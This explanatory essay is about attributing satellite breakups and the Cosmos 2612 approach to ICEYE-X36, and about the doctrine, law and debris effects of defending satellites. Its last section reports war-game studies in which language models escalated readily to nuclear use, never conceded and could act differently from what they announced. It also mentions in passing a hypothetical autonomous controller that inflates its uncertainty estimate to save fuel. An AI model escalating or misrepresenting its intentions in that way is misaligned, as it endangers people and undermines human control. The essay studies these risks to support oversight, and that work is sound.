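If learned software ever steers a satellite into a collision, people on the ground will at first see only fragments. Attribution means establishing what caused an event in orbit, who was responsible and whether anyone intended it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. When Galaxy 15 drifted through geostationary orbit in 2010, other operators knew whose satellite it was and where it was going, but nobody was controlling it.

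### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and telescope tracking | Time of a breakup, orbits of the fragments, dates and sizes of burns | Armed forces, tracking companies, amateurs |
| Pictures from other satellites | Whether a satellite is whole and which parts are missing | Imaging companies, armed forces |
| Radio signals | Whether a satellite is transmitting, and from where | Operators, monitoring companies, intelligence agencies |
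| Telemetry | Temperatures, pressures and rotation before the event | The operator |
| Command and decision logs | Who ordered a burn, or which program chose it | The operator |
| Plans and internal messages | Whether anyone meant it | The operator and its government |

Tracking is the easiest of these for outsiders. Langbroek, Bassa and Molczan's *Tracking the Dark Side on a Shoestring Budget* describes an informal group of observers who do much of this work with modest, off-the-shelf equipment. Radio monitoring requires more equipment. The American company Kratos uses a worldwide network of antennas to locate satellites to within 100 m, according to The Space Review.

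Neither method normally shows who sent a command. Ground stations send commands in a narrow upward beam that a listener elsewhere on the ground can rarely pick up. The operator therefore holds most of the evidence about control and intent.

### The breakups of autumn 2026

Three satellites broke up in about five weeks in autumn 2026, and outside observers could not establish the cause of any of them.

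| Satellite | Breakup | What trackers reported | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaogan-50 (02), Chinese, launched in March 2026 | Early September, 952 km | At least 43 large fragments by 4 September | Propulsion failure, battery failure or collision |
| USA 32, American, launched in 1988 | 13 September, about 770 km | The breakup itself, announced four days later | Cause and number of fragments |
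| Meteor 2-7, Soviet, launched in 1981 | 5 October, 855 km | Tens of fragments, and within four days a time accurate to 10 minutes | Explosion or collision |

**Yaogan-50 (02).** InternetUA's *Китайський супутник знищено на орбіті* (2026) gives the count of 43 fragments and the three possible causes. The fragments spread across altitudes of about 600 to 1,100 km, according to Stone (2026), in *Cross the sea by deceiving the sky*. Their speeds follow from this spread. A fragment thrown backward or forward at a speed Δv changes its height on the far side of the orbit by about

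4r × Δv / v,

where r is the distance from the Earth's center and v the orbital speed. To sink from 952 km to 600 km, a fragment must have left at about 90 m/s, and to rise to 1,100 km, at about 40 m/s. A bursting tank and a collision can both throw large pieces that fast, so the speeds do not identify the cause.

The number of fragments is slightly more informative. NASA's standard breakup model predicts about 900 fragments larger than 10 cm when a collision completely shatters one tonne of material. A count of 43 is far lower, which is evidence against such a collision. But cataloging the debris takes months, so the count may rise, and a small fragment could have hit a tank or battery without shattering the whole satellite.

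The US National Reconnaissance Office launched **USA 32** to intercept Soviet radar and radio signals. On 28 September, 15 days after the satellite broke up, experts did not know the cause or how many pieces there were, although the headline of Live Science's *An American Cold War-era spy satellite just exploded above Earth* describes the breakup as an explosion. The satellite had probably stopped working decades earlier, so they had no telemetry to consult.

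*Another satellite breakup raises concerns about space junk* (Whitt, 2026) reports that LeoLabs detected several objects near Meteor 2-7, an old weather satellite, after it passed over Western Australia. Other radars confirmed the breakup. Jim Shell, a debris expert, put the time at 09:45 UTC, give or take 10 minutes. Analysts find such a time by tracing the fragments' orbits backward until they meet. The satellite travelled about 9,000 km in that 20-minute window. A search for tracked objects that crossed this stretch could identify a large object that caused the breakup, but not one too small to track.

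Shell suspected that an untracked fragment hit Meteor 2-7. Debris is dense at 855 km, and the satellite was near its highest latitude, where debris is densest. The location is fairly weak evidence, because even if debris there were three times as dense as on the rest of the orbit, the odds of a collision over an explosion would only triple. Shell wrote, "We will likely never know". *A dead Soviet satellite just broke apart in orbit (again)* (Tingley, 2026) reports that the satellite had also broken apart in March 2004. The earlier breakup may point to a fault on board, though it could also have weakened the structure enough for a small impact to break it.

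By contrast, outsiders quickly traced the two Starlink breakups to a probable onboard fault, in one case with the help of a photograph and a statement from SpaceX. Both satellites were modern and had an active operator with recent telemetry. Yaogan-50 (02) was only six months old, so its operator may well have useful telemetry too, but outsiders would need China to publish it.

Stone, a former US defense official, asks whether recent breakups of Chinese spacecraft and rockets could be part of a strategy. Besides Yaogan-50 (02), he cites two rocket breakups, in June and August, that left debris at altitudes of roughly 335 to 480 km, where many Starlink satellites fly. Such debris makes other operators use fuel and effort to avoid it, and China can call the breakups accidents. He accepts that ordinary engineering failure may explain them.

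The events fit deliberate debris-making rather poorly. Drag soon clears debris from the lower altitudes, and China lost a new reconnaissance satellite in the September breakup, which scattered fragments mostly above Starlink. Stone also considers the weaker possibility that China only takes advantage of real accidents. Tracking data cannot test this, because the fragments would look the same either way.

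### When a satellite fails near a rival's craft

Suppose a satellite suddenly stops working while a rival's craft is nearby, and there are no other clues. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that the satellite was attacked. The numbers in this example are invented.

Each visit by the rival's craft lasts ten days. The satellite has a 2% chance of failing in any year, so it fails by coincidence in about 5.5 of every 10,000 visits. In peacetime, one visit in 10,000 ends in an attack that disables the satellite. In another two, the visiting craft disables it by accident, perhaps because its software steers badly. A satellite thus fails in 8.5 of every 10,000 visits, and the chance that a given failure was an attack is

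1 / (1 + 2 + 5.5) ≈ 12%.

The table also includes a solar storm that makes ordinary failures ten times as common, and a crisis in which one visit in 100 ends in an attack. The three middle columns give the number of cases per 10,000 visits.

| Situation | Attacks | Accidents by the visiting craft | Ordinary failures | Chance of an attack, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 12% |
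| Peacetime with a solar storm | 1 | 2 | 55 | 2% |
| Crisis | 100 | 2 | 5.5 | 93% |
| Crisis with a solar storm | 100 | 2 | 55 | 64% |

In peacetime an attack is unlikely, however suspicious the failure looks, because satellites break down far more often than anyone attacks them. In a crisis, the same failure with the same tracking data is almost certainly an attack. The two conclusions differ only because of what is assumed about the rival's plans, and that assumption may be wrong. If the true attack rate in the crisis were one visit in 1,000, the probability of an attack would be 57% instead of 93%. Two governments with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

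The timing of a failure can help identify its physical cause without showing whether it was intentional. Suppose the satellite fails in the hour of closest approach. Half of all attacks and half of all accidents by the visiting craft happen in that hour, but only one in 240 ordinary failures does. In peacetime, the probability that the visiting craft caused the failure is then over 98%. But the probability of an attack is only 33%, because accidents by visiting craft are twice as common as attacks.

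Telemetry can outweigh even a strong suspicion of an attack. Suppose the satellite's battery overheated for two hours before it failed, and that such overheating precedes half of ordinary failures but only 1% of failures that a visiting craft causes. In the crisis without a storm, this evidence would cut the chance of an attack from 93% to 27%. But only the satellite's owner has this telemetry, and the owner has to trust the readings enough to accept that nobody attacked.

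### The approach to ICEYE-X36

In October 2026, trackers watched the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 approach ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite that reportedly serves Ukraine. On 17 October, the Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek wondered in *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (SatTrackCam Leiden, 2026) whether he was watching preparations for the first real attack by one satellite on another. He added that if ICEYE-X36 failed that night, the failure would be very suspicious but still hard to blame on Cosmos 2612 with certainty.

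ICEYE-X36 belongs to ICEYE, a company founded in Finland, but is registered in the United States. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation, according to Supercluster. Russia launched Cosmos 2612 with five other satellites in April 2026. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* reports that there is no public information on their type or purpose.

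The first approaches came in May. According to *Space War Watch* (2026), a tracking page from the newsletter America 2.0, five of the six satellites used a lot of fuel to move into ICEYE-X36's orbital plane, and Cosmos 2609 came within 2.5 km on 26 May. RUSI's *Checkmate?* counts four satellites and calls their intention unclear. Supercluster reports that the tracking-software company COMSPOC estimated the distance of a pass by Cosmos 2614 on 29 May at 43 km. None of the satellites stayed in the plane. Langbroek at first thought the similar orbits might be accidental, and Jonathan McDowell also had doubts about the May approaches.

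Cosmos 2612 began maneuvering again on 30 September.

| Date | Event | Distance from ICEYE-X36 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | A burn puts Cosmos 2612 in the same plane | About 475 km behind |
| 15 and 16 October | Further burns, then a slow pass on the 16th | Estimates of 3 and 4.5 km |
| 17 October | The two remain close | 1 to 2 km |
| 18 October | Another burn | No estimate |
| 19 October | Closest approach in one online database | 26 m |

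The true minimum distance is uncertain. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* puts it below 1 km, while Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) finds reports ranging from 500 m down to 26 m. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) also gives the 26 m figure, which the page's sharing text describes as a prediction. According to America 2.0, public orbit data cannot resolve a gap below about 2 km. A figure of 26 m from such data could therefore reflect a real distance of many hundreds of meters.

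The evidence that Russia meant to approach is much better. Turning an orbit by one degree at this altitude takes a burn of about 130 m/s, and few operators would use that much fuel without a reason. To close a gap of 475 km in four days, Cosmos 2612 had to fly only about 800 m lower than ICEYE-X36, and it could then match its height with a burn of about half a meter per second. Langbroek concluded that the burns were clearly meant to bring the satellites together and match their orbits. *'The West can't stop me'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the US government also blamed Russia for a deliberate approach. *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* (Eckel) reports that American officials called it "deliberately reckless".

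Russia's motive is less clear. In *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, Li (2026) suggested on 15 October that Russia might be preparing an attack and betting that the West would not respond forcefully. A commentator quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought it was more a matter of "demonstrating military prowess" in a way that Ukraine could not answer. Russia may also have wanted to inspect the satellite, listen to its signals or practice for a later attack. The Russian news site Lenta.ru, in *В маневрах российского «Космоса-2612» увидели прелюдию к противоспутниковой атаке* (2026), called ICEYE-X36 a Western spy satellite and attributed the talk of an attack to an American outlet.

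The path fits several of these purposes. In *Russia’s “Cat-and-Mouse” Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*, David (2026) reports Langbroek's comment that the burn on 18 October could have started a departure or another approach. America 2.0 had set a test in advance. Without maneuvering, Cosmos 2612 would drift at least 15 km behind by 24 October, so if it was still within a few kilometers, it must have maneuvered to stay. This is a sensible test of whether Russia wanted to remain nearby, but a satellite might stay for an inspection as well as for an attack.

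An accurate minimum distance would help more to judge intent. A telescope 10 cm wide can, in principle, show details of about 7 mm from 1 km away, so an inspection does not require a pass at 26 m. If Cosmos 2612 did come that close on purpose, intimidation or practice for an attack would be more likely explanations.

The behavior of earlier Russian satellites makes an attack conceivable but gives no reliable way to estimate its probability. In GEO, Luch typically parked about 0.1 degrees, or some 74 km, from its targets. The Space Review argues that this put it inside the radio beam that ground stations aim at the neighboring satellite, which strongly suggests eavesdropping. In LEO, two satellites launched in 2017 and 2019 each released a smaller satellite, which then released a fast object. According to The Space Review's *Project Nivelir*, the Pentagon believes these objects were anti-satellite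 weapons, although Russia described the missions as remote sensing and inspection. America 2.0 reports that Li had found no public evidence that Russia had released such an object near another country's satellite.

No attack had followed by 6 November, when the Foreign Policy Research Institute looked back at the episode. Russia could still have rehearsed an attack, or considered one and called it off. ICEYE told David only that it was tracking the situation closely and had designed its constellation to be resilient.

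### What autonomy adds

When a spacecraft is controlled entirely from the ground, somebody orders every burn, and an investigator can find the order in the command log. If the spacecraft plans its own maneuvers, its operator may have uploaded a goal weeks earlier and left the program to choose the time and the path. The command log would then contain no order for the burn, whether the program made a mistake or did what the operator wanted. An investigator would have to look for intent in the goal, in the limits placed on the program and, for a neural network, in the behavior that its training rewarded.

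A decision log would help investigators. It should include the sensor readings, the software version, the options the software evaluated and the action it selected. Investigators could then rerun the same software on those readings to see whether it produces the same burn. If it doesn't, somebody may have sent a command or altered the program, or the log may be incomplete. If it does, they could change the readings one at a time to find what triggered the burn. For the imagined controller that inflates its covariance to save fuel, they would also need the raw tracking data to calculate the real uncertainty.

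Even a perfect replay would not show whether engineers intended the behavior. A government could build software that approaches a rival's satellite under certain conditions, then call the approach a malfunction. This excuse becomes more believable as real software errors become more common. If accidents by visiting craft rose from 2 to 20 per 10,000 visits in the earlier example, the peacetime chance that a failure was an attack would fall from 12% to 4%.

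A single unexpected burn minutes before a close pass could easily be a software error, but an operator who stays silent through a series of burns has a much weaker case for blaming the software. Cosmos 2612 maneuvered on at least five dates over 18 days, which would normally give its controllers plenty of time to notice an error and intervene. If they had lost control, they could have warned ICEYE and published a forecast of the satellite's path.

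### Logs, shared tracking and secrecy

Operators could make their logs much harder to falsify afterwards. In a tamper-evident log, a program computes a short digest, a kind of digital fingerprint, from each new entry and the previous digest:

digestₙ = H(digestₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

The function H gives a completely different result if even one character of its input changes. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later digest. The satellite regularly sends its latest digest to an outside body, which can learn practically nothing about the log from it. A 32-byte digest every ten minutes adds up to less than 5 kilobytes a day. After an incident, the operator discloses the relevant entries, and the outside body checks them against the digests it already holds.

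A matching digest shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the satellite sent the digest. An operator or a hijacker could write false entries from the start, and the log would also record false sensor readings. Hitomi's log, for example, would have contained a rotation that was not happening. If a satellite breaks up suddenly, any entries it has not yet sent to the ground are lost.

Sharing tracking data would fill some of these gaps. Even a tiny burn soon puts a satellite far from its predicted position, so outside trackers could often detect one that the operator had left out of the log. Sharing could probably also establish how close Cosmos 2612 came to ICEYE-X36. If both satellites carry GPS or similar receivers, ICEYE and Russia each know their own satellite's position to within meters, and they could calculate the distance by combining the two. Before the Iridium collision,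 each side also had information that the other needed.

States have understandable reasons to refuse to share such data. Releasing a precise measurement of another country's satellite reveals how good a state's own sensors are. A rival could use a decision log to learn how to make a satellite waste fuel on needless avoidance burns, and an accurate log may prove that its owner was at fault. Telemetry can also expose a secret mission. China says its Yaogan-50 satellites survey land and estimate harvests, but InternetUA relays a report that they gather military intelligence. The United States fully declassified USA 32's mission only in 2026, 38 years after its launch.

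Commercial trackers avoid part of this problem because they can publish results without exposing military sensors, as LeoLabs did with Meteor 2-7. Governments could agree to disclose logs only for the minutes around an incident, and only to a small group of inspectors. Commercial operators could adopt this fairly easily, since many already report to regulators. Armed forces would have more to hide, and they fly the satellites whose approaches are hardest to explain.

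## Doctrine, weapons and war games on defending satellites

When a rival's spacecraft approaches a satellite, the commander responsible for the satellite usually has to act before anyone can establish the craft's purpose. Armed forces prepare for this with doctrine, which describes how they expect to fight, and with rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when and how they may use force. Much American doctrine on space is public, but most of the rules of engagement are secret.

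### American doctrine

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (April 2025), a framework for planners, lists offensive actions against satellites in orbit, their radio links and sites on the ground. Passive defense includes moving satellites, hardening them and spreading their work over many spacecraft. Active defense includes escort, in which one spacecraft protects another, and counterattack.

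Under the framework, forces may defend themselves with force after a "hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent", if an appropriate authority has approved it. This leaves much to judgment, and the Space Force acknowledges that an attack on an enemy's anti-satellite weapon can count as either an offensive strike or a defensive counterattack.

The framework is vaguer about automation. It calls war a human activity but notes that spacecraft depend on automated systems that "filter or reduce human decision making", and it leaves for further analysis how and when people should intervene. It says the most striking example of mutual denial would be a region so full of debris that no one could use it. It considers mutual denial undesirable because American forces rely so heavily on space. However, it sets only a loose limit on American operations, which should not "completely jeopardize" the long-term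 safety of space.

The Space Force also warns commanders against rules of engagement so strict that their people hesitate to act. Lieutenant General Shawn Bratton, who presented the framework, said it changed neither policy nor the rules of engagement, according to Military Times' *New Space Force warfighting framework sharpens weaponization plans* (2025). He told Defense One (2025) that officials still had to discuss how and when the service would conduct such operations.

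*Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space*, an article from the think tank CSIS, describes how the secret rules are generally organized. Standing rules always apply and let commanders defend their own forces, while supplemental rules cover particular missions. The United States has traditionally kept the authority to use weapons against satellites at very high levels, although it has reportedly delegated authority for some actions with reversible effects. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any American satellite is allowed to jam or attack on its own.

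### Weapons and guards in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" but refused to elaborate, according to Smith (2026), *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation guessed that he meant jammers, which create no debris. She told Smith that no official had previously acknowledged placing a purpose-built weapon in space, as opposed to a satellite that could also serve as one.

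Meink chose the phrase deliberately, according to Albon's *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026). General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, cited Russian and Chinese advances as the reason for the disclosure, according to Novelly's *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit* (2026). China and Russia accused the United States of fueling an arms race, according to Ynet's *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space* (2026). Samson worried that both countries would use Meink's statement to justify their own weapons. Disclosure can deter an attack only if rivals believe the weapons work, and Meink gave them little information to judge whether they do.

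More weapons may come from Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which includes interceptors based in orbit. Meink said these interceptors had gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in less than a year. An interceptor that can hit a missile above the atmosphere can probably hit a satellite too. India destroyed a satellite in 2019 with a modified missile-defense weapon.

Several countries also fly satellites that inspect others or could guard them. The United States has operated inspectors near GEO since 2014. In early 2022, one of them approached two new Chinese satellites, which moved off in opposite directions. American officials say five Chinese satellites practiced coordinated close maneuvers in LEO in 2024. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) cites more than six unexplained Chinese and Russian approaches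 to other countries' satellites between January 2024 and March 2025.

France announced plans for guard satellites in 2019, after the Russian satellite Luch approached a French-Italian military satellite. In September 2025 an American satellite moved close to the British military satellite Skynet 5A to inspect it, with Britain's agreement. Such an inspection would look much like a hostile one to a third country tracking it. A guard satellite also needs the same sensors, fuel and steering as an attacking one, so the operator of a nearby satellite cannot easily tell them apart.

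### When a state may use force

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defense against an armed attack. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter to space. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons.

Whether a state may defend a satellite by force depends on four conditions, which O’Meara, in *Self-defence in outer space*, discusses in detail.

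Only grave uses of force count as an armed attack. Jamming or a limited cyberattack may not qualify, in which case the victim must respond without force. It can also be unclear which state was attacked. The satellite ICEYE-X36, for example, has ties to both Finland and the United States.

Some states and scholars accept self-defense against an imminent attack, while others require that the attack has begun. CSIS considers a missile on its way to a satellite a fairly clear case, but finds it much harder to classify a satellite that helps an enemy aim at troops on the ground.

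Under the principle of necessity, a state may use force only as a last resort and only against the aggressor. If a satellite can move safely out of the way, its owner can't easily argue that destroying the other craft was necessary.

**Proportionality.** Even a necessary response can be unlawful if it does too much harm to civilians or other states. Debris makes this condition especially hard to meet in orbit, because fragments threaten satellites whose owners have no part in the dispute.

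In the Woomera Manual of 2024, an international group of experts set out 48 legal rules on military activities in space. The editors based them on treaties and on what states do, and left some questions partly open where states had done little. Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), an article co-written by one of the editors, gives jamming as an example. No state in more than 60 years has called the jamming of its satellite a use of force, so the experts concluded that jamming is unlikely to be one. They made an exception for early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches, because states have made the same exception.

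The same method suggests that a close approach alone is unlikely to justify force. France called Luch's approach espionage, and American officials called the approach to ICEYE-X36 reckless, but neither government publicly claimed an armed attack. The case for force is stronger if the craft releases a weapon or steers onto a collision course, although a navigation fault can also put a craft on such a course, as it did with DART.

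A speaker on a panel about the manual warned that other countries could see servicing and debris removal as threatening, according to Georgetown Law's *Security in Outer Space* (2025). In *Too Close for Comfort?* (2025), Kunyang Li proposes that states keep military systems visibly and physically separate from civilian ones. Separation would help an attacker spare civilian satellites, but armed forces increasingly rent capacity on commercial ones.

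Space law makes states broadly responsible for what their companies do in space, and the Liability Convention covers damage. But the manual's editors concluded that this responsibility does not extend to armed attack. A private servicing vehicle that rams a foreign satellite would therefore not automatically make its home state an attacker.

### What each response leaves behind

A commander has several options short of destroying the other craft.

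| Response | Debris | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn its operator | None | The operator may ignore the warning or have lost control |
| Dodge | None | It takes fuel, and the craft may follow |
| Jam its radio link | None directly | An autonomous craft may carry on without the link |
| Blind or disable it with a laser or microwaves | None directly | It may become a dead satellite that cannot avoid anything |
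| Ram it or hit it with a missile | Often hundreds or thousands of tracked fragments | The fragments endanger everyone, including the defender |

Jamming works well against a spacecraft that a person is steering from the ground. If an onboard program is steering, jamming may make matters worse, because it blocks the link the operator needs to stop the program. A defender who suspects a malfunction should therefore leave the link open and call the operator.

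States have destroyed satellites with missiles several times, always their own. The table lists four cases since 2007.

| Event | Altitude | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China destroys Fengyun-1C, 2007 | 890 km | More than 3,000 | Most are still in orbit |
| United States destroys USA 193, 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | All fell within two years |
| India destroys Microsat-R, 2019 | 283 km | 129 | All fell within about three years |
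| Russia destroys Cosmos 1408, 2021 | 480 km | About 1,500 within three months | Most have fallen |

*The Role of NewSpace in Furthering Canadian Astronomy* (2019) gives the altitude of the Chinese test. That test did by far the most lasting damage because it took place so high up.

Intercepting a satellite at low altitude reduces the debris risk but does not eliminate it. *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (Thiele and Boley, 2021) reports that ten of the 57 fragments from India's test still in orbit after four months rose above 1,000 km. An impact at 283 km can throw a fragment into an elongated orbit that crosses most of LEO on each revolution.

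Thiele and Boley simulated what such a strike would do among large constellations. They began with NASA's standard breakup model, in which the number of fragments longer than L meters is

0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71,

where M is the shattered mass in kilograms. They then adjusted the numbers so that the fragments' total mass matched the satellite's. For the Indian strike this gave 1,168 fragments longer than 10 cm and more than 300,000 longer than 3 mm. They followed a sample of 1,000 fragments through a map of satellite density until drag removed them or a time limit passed. They calculated each fragment's chance of a hit from the local density, much as the CRASH Clock does, with an assumed satellite area of 10 square meters.

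The table gives the chance that at least one fragment hits a satellite while the debris is in orbit. Each range covers results from NASA's model and a simpler model in which drag on the fragments is weaker, so they stay up longer.

| Strike | Fragments counted | Satellites in orbit at about the time | 65,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like India's | Over 10 cm | 0.04 to 0.3% | 2 to 8% |
| Like India's | Over 3 mm | 8 to 61% | 90 to 100% |
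| Like Russia's | Over 10 cm | 5 to 10% | 17 to 40% |
| Like Russia's | Over 3 mm | 99 to 100% | 100% |

A 3 mm fragment may do little harm. The most worrying fragments are those between 1 and 10 cm, which are lethal but too small to track. For a strike like India's among 65,000 satellites, NASA's model gives a 28% chance of a hit by a fragment over 1 cm and a 2% chance of a hit by one over 10 cm, so the risk from fragments between those sizes is about 27%.

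Neither model is clearly better. The simpler one matched the slow fall of India's debris, while NASA's matched Russia's debris over the first three months. Both leave out avoidance maneuvers, so their figures for large fragments are too high. They also leave out collisions after the first, so they underestimate the total danger.

A war would probably involve more than one strike. Ten strikes like India's, each with a 28% chance of a hit by a fragment over 1 cm, would give a 96% chance of at least one hit and an average of about three. Drag would still clear nearly all this debris within a few years. But debris from ten strikes near 850 km would stay for about a century in the region where the long-term models already predict growth.

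### How long a commander has

Some analysts argue that physical limits will force armed forces to let machines decide. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American early-warning satellite in GEO with "mere seconds" to escape an approaching craft, and says a "massive light-time delay" makes human control impossible.

A radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel to GEO and back, and less than 0.02 seconds for a satellite at 550 km in direct view of its ground station. An approval that takes ten minutes lasts about 2,500 times as long as the round trip to GEO, so eliminating the signal delay would barely shorten the commander's response.

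The time available depends mainly on how the threat arrives. Cosmos 2612 closed a gap of 475 km in four days, an average of 1.4 m/s. At that speed the last 10 km take two hours. An attacker in a hurry could fire its engine all the way, and would then cover a distance d in a time

t = √(2d/a),

where a is its acceleration. A one-tonne craft with a 400-newton engine accelerates at 0.4 m/s².

| Threat | Time until it arrives |
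|---|---|
| Craft drifting in from 10 km at 1.4 m/s | 2 hours |
| Craft accelerating from 10 km | 3.7 minutes |
| Craft accelerating from 1 km | 71 seconds |
| Craft accelerating from 100 m | 22 seconds |
| Missile from the ground to 283 km | About 3 minutes |
| Missile from the ground to GEO | About 4 hours |
| Object crossing at 10 km/s, first seen 1,000 km away | 100 seconds |

The Space Review's scenario is therefore possible, but only if the attacker is already very close. A commander who lets an unknown craft settle 100 m from an early-warning satellite has lost most of the available time before the attack begins.

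A crossing at 10 km/s leaves less time. Trackers usually know the orbits days ahead, but an attacker due to miss by 1 km could turn the pass into a hit with a late burn of 10 m/s, about 100 seconds before the encounter. If the defender's software notices with 50 seconds left, a satellite with a chemical thruster that gives 0.08 m/s² can still move 100 m aside, while one with an electric thruster that gives 0.0001 m/s² can move only about 12 cm. Letting a machine decide instantly, rather than waiting for a person, would not help the second satellite.

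Other delays are far longer than the signal's travel time. Detecting a small burn in GEO by telescope may take hours, especially in cloud or daylight. A satellite in LEO without a relay may be out of contact for an hour or more. An officer then has to identify the craft, consult a lawyer and perhaps wake a superior. Better sensors, relay satellites and a duty officer with clear authority would shorten these delays without giving a machine any power to attack.

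Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy, because if an enemy cuts the link, the satellite has to act alone or do nothing. Laser attacks are also a reason. The beam travels at the speed of light, so no one can respond before it arrives, and only an onboard program can close a camera's shutter in time to limit the damage. These are good reasons to let a satellite dodge or protect itself, but they do not show that it should be allowed to shoot.

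False alarms are the main reason for treating automated dodging and automated firing differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one close approach in 1,000 is an attack, and that onboard software recognizes 99% of attacks but mistakes 1% of innocent approaches for attacks. In 1,000 approaches it will raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. Dodging in response to the false alarms would waste some fuel, while firing would destroy ten harmless spacecraft to stop one attack.

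### Simulated duels

Eddy and colleagues tested how much the choice of software matters when two spacecraft maneuver against each other at close range. In the simulator they built, each spacecraft can run anything from a simple feedback rule to a planner that simulates many possible futures before every burn. They compared the programs in 90 combinations of thrust, fuel, sensors and other conditions, using the same starting positions for each program.

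In one game, a pursuer tried to catch a fleeing spacecraft. Fuel determined the outcome of most of these encounters. Against five of the six evading programs, the choice of pursuing program changed the chance of capture by 10% or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. In the other game, a guard tried to keep an attacker away from a satellite. Better guard software raised the chance of a successful defense by at least 10% in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations, as long as the attacker was able to reach the satellite.

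A satellite that flies alone would thus gain more from a larger fuel tank than from better software, while a guard satellite would gain from both. The guard's software has to plan its path well, but a person could still decide whether the guard may use force or only block another spacecraft's path.

The simulation also scores the guard in a way that real operators should probably avoid. The guard wins either by coming within a set distance of the attacker or by keeping it out until time expires. The simulation omits what the guard does to the attacker after reaching it. Even without a software fault, a real guard with this objective might chase a craft that was about to leave, and the craft's owner could interpret the chase as an attack.

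Eddy and colleagues hope that such studies will make conflict less likely. They cite bargaining theory, in which two fully informed sides avoid a destructive fight because both can foresee how it would end. But satellite owners keep their fuel reserves and weapons secret, so each side would have to guess the quantities that determine the game's outcome.

### War games with people and language models

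Since 2001 the US military has run a series of space war games named after General Bernard Schriever, and allies have taken part in recent years. It publishes little about the results, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how commanders would respond to an ambiguous approach to a satellite. Researchers have recently published much more about games between language models. None of the language-model games described here involves satellites, but they are relevant because armed forces are exploring the use of such models as advisers.

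In a 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues, eight language-model agents played countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons, and that the researchers found no predictable pattern.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

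At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about asking such a model for advice while telling it that only seconds remain.

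Payne's game also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lower but already extreme action, and an accident escalated it. A satellite that malfunctions near a rival's craft creates the same problem, because the rival may not know it was an accident.

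Communication may help when each side fears that the other will strike first. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on a repeated game with this problem. Adding a third player raised the chance of war by 16 percentage points. Letting the players communicate made it less common for both to strike first, although the remaining wars were more often started by one side alone.

These findings may not transfer to real crises. Nothing was at stake for the models, newer models have replaced those that Payne tested, and behavior varied with the model and even with the country it played. A guard satellite is also more likely to run a conventional planner than a language model. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. That result supports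 keeping people in charge of the final decision, but it doesn't show how often a model would give bad advice about a satellite.

### Machine defense, human approval and agreed distances

Supporters of preauthorized defense want commanders to set limits in advance and let the satellite act within them. The Space Review's article on authority calls for explicit thresholds in doctrine, limits built into the hardware and a record that commanders can check after contact returns. It says the Space Force's main doctrine document, also from April 2025, leaves out who holds authority over autonomous action. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* adds that somebody should be named beforehand to answer for such decisions. It also points out that the Pentagon's directive does not cover software that decides whose communications get priority in a crisis, even though this could determine which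 military unit stays connected.

This approach suits dodging, closing a shutter or switching to a backup link, but it becomes dangerous when two sides preauthorize force. If each side's guard satellite may attack any craft that comes within 10 km, a navigation error by one could make both fire, even if both are following orders.

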